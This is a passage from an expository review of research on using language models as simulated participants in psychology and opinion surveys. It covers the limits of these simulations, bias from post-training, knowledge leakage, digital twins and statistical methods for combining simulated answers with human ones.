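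The nearest recent work on Milgram's study is another team's project, described in *UnexpectedParrots*. That team scored simulated participants on eight classic experiments, including the obedience study, and found that the same persona produced significantly different responses on different models. A new obedience rate would therefore need to be reported with the model's name, just as the 75% rate is specific to text-davinci-002.

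### Memorisation

The drowsy-driver scenario that Aher's team wrote rules out only recitation of Milgram's wording. An unpublished study is a better test because its result isn't in the training data under any wording. In the final version of the 70-experiment study, correlations remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of those results cannot explain the success.

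Accurate predictions of a new experiment's results could still come from similar research in the model's training data. A model trained on many studies of political messages may predict the effect of a new message from the kinds that tended to work before. Human experts do the same, and it helps with forecasting. But it weakens the claim that simulated participants respond to the material as people would, since the model may be summarising earlier findings. Unpublished experiments whose results surprised experts would help separate these explanations, because predictions based on earlier findings would be wrong.

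Journals' preference for papers that report an effect might also contribute to the false positives, because a model trained on those papers could learn that treatments usually work. Cui's team did not test this explanation.

### Small changes of wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that a language model generalises to text that looks like its training data, not to text with a similar meaning. They reworded 30 of the moral scenarios on which Dillion's team had found a correlation of 0.95, changing a few words or even a single letter to alter the meaning greatly. People and several models then rated both versions. The table gives average ratings for six of the pairs, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

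| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Stopping one's wife from leaving home → leaving earth | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
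| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first four pairs, people changed their ratings by about three points or more, while the model's ratings hardly changed. The researchers also found notable discrepancies between people's ratings and those of CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Different models gave very different ratings to the new scenarios.

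However, GPT-4o-mini responded slightly more than people did to the last two changes, so it doesn't always ignore meaning. Some of the new sentences are also odd enough to look like typing errors, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. The 70 survey experiments are better evidence against the objection, because their conditions also differ in wording and GPT-4 predicted much of the resulting difference in people's answers. Models can evidently follow many ordinary changes of wording but still miss strange ones, which is a problem for anyone whose new experiment depends on an unusual detail.

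Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no one can feasibly build, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. The proof guarantees that a model will fail on some inputs, but it doesn't show whether those include the kind of experiment a researcher wants to run. The team advises checking a model against human responses for every new application.

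### The researcher's choices

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much results depend on decisions that a researcher could defend either way. He used nine models to simulate 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards racial groups. Across the models, he tested 252 combinations by varying the randomness or reasoning effort, how much information about each person the prompt included, and whether it presented the questions together or separately.

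Cummins checked whether each combination ranked the participants correctly, matched the spread of their scores and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires. Combinations that did well on one of these often did badly on another. He also reran the third study by Argyle's team, which compared how survey answers relate to one another in GPT-3 and in people. Across 66 combinations, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who ran only one of them could have reported either a failure or a success.

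Aher's team tuned the prompt on the validity rate, which gives limited protection because that rate measures only the form of the answers. A recent model can give a number from 1 to 6 almost every time under any of Cummins's 252 combinations, so tuning on validity would rule out few of them. It also doesn't determine which model to use or how to describe the participants. Liu and colleagues found that giving Gemini 3 Flash a full backstory raised alignment from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual cognition but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games.

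A researcher could run many combinations and publish all the results, which would expose the problem but not solve it. If the results differ, the researcher needs human data to know which to believe, and if they match, they may all share the same error.

### Does checking against people defeat the purpose?

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, a revised version of the *Six Fallacies* critique, lists six errors behind the idea of replacing participants:

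- treating the prediction of text as human intelligence
- assuming that a model represents the average person
- taking a match with human answers as an explanation of them
- attributing a mind to the model
- treating a label such as "Black woman" as if it fixed how someone behaves
- using models as the main source of evidence about the human mind

Several of these objections apply to Aher's paper. Developers build models to be more accurate than the average person, which is one reason to expect hyper-accuracy. Personas made of only a title and a surname may also turn a group label into a stereotype, and Lin recommends describing the person's circumstances in more detail.

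The last item, which Lin calls the substitution fallacy, contains the most serious argument, and it doesn't depend on any view about minds. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The researcher wants to draw a conclusion about a group of people.
2. Nobody can assume in advance that a model's answers represent that group, because the training text is skewed and post-training changes the answers further.
3. The researcher therefore needs human data to show that they do.
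4. A match on earlier questions doesn't guarantee a match on this one, since attitudes change and the training data do not.
5. The human data must therefore concern the present question.
6. A researcher who has those data has not replaced the participants.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because earlier matches can be evidence without being a guarantee. People trust a thermometer in a new room because it worked in others, and if simulations had predicted hundreds of similar experiments, that record would be some evidence about the next one. How much depends on whether the new experiment resembles the old ones. The subject of the experiments matters, since success rates were lower on race, gender and ethics. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance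 on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

Another reply accepts the whole argument and uses models alongside people. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) treat predictions as extra measurements within a randomised experiment. One method they study is prediction-powered estimation. Suppose a team simulates 10,000 real people, and 62% of the simulations support a policy. The team then asks 500 of those people, and 45% support it. Among the simulations of those 500, support is 60%, which is 15 points too high, so the team lowers its estimate for all 10,000 from 62% to 47%.

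If the 500 are a random sample, this correction removes the model's average bias, however large. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With plenty of simulated answers and the best weighting, each human participant provides as much precision as about 1/(1 − R²) participants would without the model, where R² is the share of the variation among individuals that the predictions explain. Ahn's team put that share at 1.8% for a collection of social science experiments, which would make 1,000 people plus a model about as precise as 1,018 people alone. At 10.8%, their figure for the survey predictions, the equivalent would be about 1,121 people. Combining models with people is therefore sound, but it may not save much money until models predict individuals better.

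### Trying out a study before people take part

Aher's team proposed a narrower use for simulations, forming hypotheses before research on people. Lin's argument doesn't rule out this use, but errors in effect size can undermine it. Researchers often use a pilot study to decide how many participants to recruit, and the number they need is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a two-group experiment needs about 390 people in each group. If a simulated pilot doubles the effect to 0.4, the researcher will recruit about 98 people in each group and have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

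Using a model to choose which treatments to test is safer, because the model only has to rank them correctly. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. Bickley notes the risk that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

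Researchers can also use a simulated pilot to look for faults in their questions. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues simulate a draft study with 50 personas and list possible problems for the researcher, drawn from the personas' reasoning. One draft asked how often people had encountered online content made or substantially changed by AI. A persona unfamiliar with AI reasoned that it might not recognise such content and answered "rarely", while one that knew a lot about AI answered "often". The answers therefore depended on both how much AI content people saw and how well they could recognise it. A suggested revision asked about content that people *believed* AI had made.

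The team compared this method with pilot studies on people and with a model that criticised the design without simulating anyone. The simulations produced more new criticisms, and criticisms of higher quality, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve experienced researchers then tried the tool on their own studies and found that it was useful and saved time. This is good evidence that the tool finds problems researchers recognise. Running the original and revised questions on people would further test whether the revisions improve the data.

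*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to published studies. The software reads a paper and its supplementary files, reconstructs the procedure and turns it into a program that simulated participants can run. One command shows participants something, another asks them a question, and ordinary code assigns conditions and determines what comes next. A researcher can then change the model or the wording and rerun the study, which may reveal a broken instruction or a missing step before human participants are recruited.

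Twelve social scientists each tried the software on a study they knew well, and all of them got it running. They thought it would help them understand published methods and draft new studies, but stressed that simulated results cannot substitute for human evidence. They also reviewed 98 places where the software flagged information as missing, unclear or contradictory, about eight per study. The software raises these flags while reconstructing the procedure, before any simulated participant has answered a question.

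## Comparisons with real people's answers: knowledge, variety and individuals

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the hyper-accuracy distortion, seen in the exact answers about aluminium, but they could not test this properly because OpenAI had not disclosed its training methods. Some developers now publish both a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare the two.

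### Base models and assistants

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records what one person read and did in a whole session. In one experiment, people saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English and R if it didn't. The participant in the paper's example correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but wrongly pressed it for "seaplane". A good model of people should allow for mistakes like that.

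The researchers scored a language model using the probability p it assigned to each response the person actually made. The score for each response is −log p, the negative log-likelihood, and a lower average means a better match. With natural logarithms, a response assigned a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one assigned 10% scores 2.30.

Suppose 70% of people press the right key for a certain word. A model that gives the right key a probability of 70% will score 0.61 on average. A model that gives it 99% will average 1.39, which is much worse, because it gives the mistakes made by the other 30% a probability of only 1%.

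Post-trained models predicted people less accurately than their own base models in nearly every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues report the size of the gap as Cohen's d, a difference divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving meanwhile, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

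Post-training must have changed some models' most likely answers, as well as making models too certain, like the 99% model above. Extra certainty alone doesn't change which answer is most likely. In the example, the right key is the most likely answer for both models, so both match 70% of people. If post-training had only added certainty, post-trained models should have matched people's responses at least as often as base models did, but they matched them less often.

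The gaps were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Aher's team suspected something similar. However, the likelihood measure shows only that a model predicts people less well, which can happen even if the model is no more accurate than they are. The measure therefore cannot replace asking a model the same general-knowledge questions before and after post-training.

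Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and Akata had earlier helped to build Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human responses, and their team tested it on tasks outside its training data. It predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, with a d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The problem is therefore probably the training goal, since developers usually reward an assistant for correct answers, while Centaur's developers trained it on people's answers. Centaur still has limits, as Schröder's team found with the reworded moral scenarios.

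### Ratings of things the persona has never heard of

Hyper-accuracy is easy to spot when a question has a correct answer. Lee and colleagues looked for a similar problem in ratings, which have no correct answer. In what they call knowledge leakage, facts the simulated person could not know affect the simulated answer.

They took obscure but real items, such as psyllium husk (a fibre supplement), and invented a "twin" for each with a similar-looking name, such as "psyllyer humb". The models might have learned facts about the real item but should have learned none about the twin, and the team discarded any twin that a model identified as familiar. The same persona then rated both items on a 7-point scale. Someone who has heard of neither has little reason to prefer one, so a consistent gap between the ratings suggests that facts the model had learned affected them.

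In the main test, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. When asked whether they knew it, the simulated participants said no all 96 times on each of two models. Yet they rated real items an average of 0.32 points higher than their twins when the documented facts about the real items were favourable. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five Gemini and GPT models tested. Asking simulated participants whether they know an item is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

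For items with unfavourable facts, the average gap was close to zero, at 0.08 points, because two opposite results nearly cancelled out. Real items scored 0.36 points lower than their twins when the question was about a documented hazard, and 0.44 points higher when it was about a company or organisation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a real name may raise a rating because it is familiar, while bad facts lower it. A researcher who looked only at the overall average could wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked.

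The main weakness is that no people rated the same pairs. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to psyllyer humb, because "husk" is a real word and suggests a grain. The invented names also carried some hints, since with no persona in the prompt, the models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points above those of unfavourable ones. Some of the 0.32 points could therefore be a reaction to the names that people would share, and only ratings from people could show how much.

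### Surveys of public opinion

Pollsters have a strong reason to want simulated respondents. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Verasight sells surveys of human panels, so it competes with simulations. It also reports that Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents.

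In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as survey respondents. The simulated answers varied less than real ones, and small changes to the prompt altered them. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. If a human poll changes over that time, opinion may have changed, but a change in ChatGPT's answers may only mean that OpenAI updated the model.

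In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. The researchers also examined topical questions, expressions of certainty, factual knowledge and differences between AI models. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

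In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the team reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Both errors can have the same cause. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If every simulated person gives the most common answer in their party, support becomes 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. The gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 100, and disagreement within each party disappears. With equal numbers in each party, overall support only changes from 55% to 50%, so a researcher who checked just the total might think the simulation had worked.

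Ahn and colleagues measured the loss of variety in four public datasets of simulated and real answers. In three of them, the simulated answers to a typical question had only 49% to 63% of the human standard deviation. In the fourth, which contains GPT-3 predictions by Argyle's team, the figure was 99%. GPT-3 was a base model, so this fits the suspicion that post-training reduces variety. But the fourth dataset also differs in its subject and prompts, and the comparison uses only four of its questions.

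Even with the right variety, the opinions might combine in the wrong ways. Argyle's team had found that relationships between survey answers in GPT-3 closely matched those in people. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, using 52 questions to examine how strongly people's opinions on different issues go together. A model could give correct averages for trust in banks and trust in the courts but mislead a researcher about whether people who distrust one also distrust the other.

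### Measurement or forecast?

All these tests assume that the human survey is right. The computer scientist Ben Recht questions this in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026). He likes Pew's study but asks which sample we should believe when the simulated and real ones differ, and whether we trust the answers from an online panel.

Recht's answer depends on whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts something that has not happened yet, such as the number of votes a candidate will get. It is fine to make one from a model without talking to voters. Some experts predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating, and pollsters already use models to adjust their results. A measurement has to be of something that exists and can be expressed as a number, and Recht doubts that we know what a percentage of public opinion represents, even when real people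 supply the answers.

This means that a simulation used for forecasting needs only a good record of predictions, even if its simulated voters don't resemble real people. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared simulated surveys with polling averages from the same day in 14 US Senate races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the simulated surveys and 6.4 points for the polling averages. However, 14 races is a small sample, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the result.

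A simulated survey is a forecast of what people would say if asked. No later event will show whether a forecast of opinion was right, so the natural check is to ask people. If a scandal changed their minds yesterday, a survey today can detect the change, but a model can do so only if someone gives it the news and it correctly predicts the reaction.

Recht's doubt about human panels is fair, but it applies to some surveys much more than others. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that surveys measure attitudes well but are worse at predicting who will vote, partly because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. He also describes fake respondents, including AI-enabled ones, in cheap surveys that let anyone sign up. If a simulation disagreed with one of those surveys, the simulation might well be more accurate. That argument is much weaker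 when the simulation disagrees with a carefully recruited sample. Recht's broader doubt about what surveys measure applies to the simulations too, since they are built to reproduce the same percentages.

### Predicting particular people

A digital twin should match an individual as well as a group. Park, who led the work on the simulated town of Smallville, later tried to simulate real individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). According to Ahn and colleagues, his team built agents from what about 1,000 people said about themselves, including in two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

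The 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated their answers 80% of the time, an agent that matched 68% of them would score 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is sensible because people are not perfectly consistent. But an agent can get many answers right just by predicting what most people say, and the ratio does not separate that from knowledge of the individual.

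In a small example, Ella and Finn rate their support for two policies from 0 to 100, and a model predicts their ratings.

| | Ella | Finn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals, real | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Free school meals, simulated | 78 | 82 | 80 |
| Tax on meat, real | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Tax on meat, simulated | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Each prediction is off by 12 points, so the model scores 88 out of 100 for accuracy. The correlation between the four real and four simulated ratings is 0.93. Yet on both policies the model is wrong about how Ella and Finn differ. Its scores are high only because it correctly predicts that school meals are more popular than a tax on meat. Someone who knew nothing about either person but predicted 80 for school meals and 20 for the tax would be off by 10 points each time and score 90.

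In all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A researcher can't use the average in place of a simulation, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question. But the result shows that a high accuracy score is weak evidence that a model can tell people apart. Of the 77 papers the team reviewed, only six compared simulated answers with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported a comparison with the average.

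A stricter test subtracts each question's average from both the real and simulated answers, then compares the remainders, which show how each person differs from other people. The models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these differences. When the team swapped the predictions among participants in one dataset, the share fell from 4.4% to below 0.04%, so the models had used some information about the individuals.

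Ahn and colleagues checked whether people's answers were too random for anyone to predict them much better. They used a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61% of the variation in personal differences was stable. The model explained about 5%, so it missed most of the predictable variation.

Nearly all of the stable differences between people concerned particular questions, and very little came from a general habit of giving high or low ratings. Someone might like jazz more and coriander less than most people do, and a description of their age, job and personality won't reveal either. The model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers to the same questions.

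One of the four datasets comes from a large test of digital twins by Peng and colleagues, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built the twins from people's answers to earlier surveys and used them to predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies. Within each question, the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers averaged about 0.2. Even a perfect twin could not reach a correlation of 1, because people answer inconsistently. If 61% of the variation were stable here too, the maximum would be about 0.78.

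More information about each person helped, but not by much. In the data from Peng's team, the share of personal differences explained rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full survey records. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 9% using the same records, so the records contained useful information that the language model did not use. But the regression had an advantage because it was also trained on other people's answers to each new question.

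Binz and colleagues found even less benefit in Psych-201, where adding details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses changed prediction quality by between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02. The result was the same in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that each transcript already contains the person's earlier responses in the session, which could improve predictions more than a description would.

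Training on human answers, which helped Centaur, had a mixed effect on the twins. After Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, the spread of its predictions for a typical question rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But its predictions of who would give which answer became no more accurate. It got worse at predicting question-specific differences between participants, which accounted for 4.3 percentage points of the variation explained before fine-tuning and 1.7 after.

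The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the subject of the question. In the dataset where people answered twice, its predictions of question-specific differences explained 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions unrelated to policies. People's differences were about equally stable in both sets of questions. Argyle's team had its best results on voting, which is much easier to predict if you know a person's party, and policy questions may be easier for the same reason.
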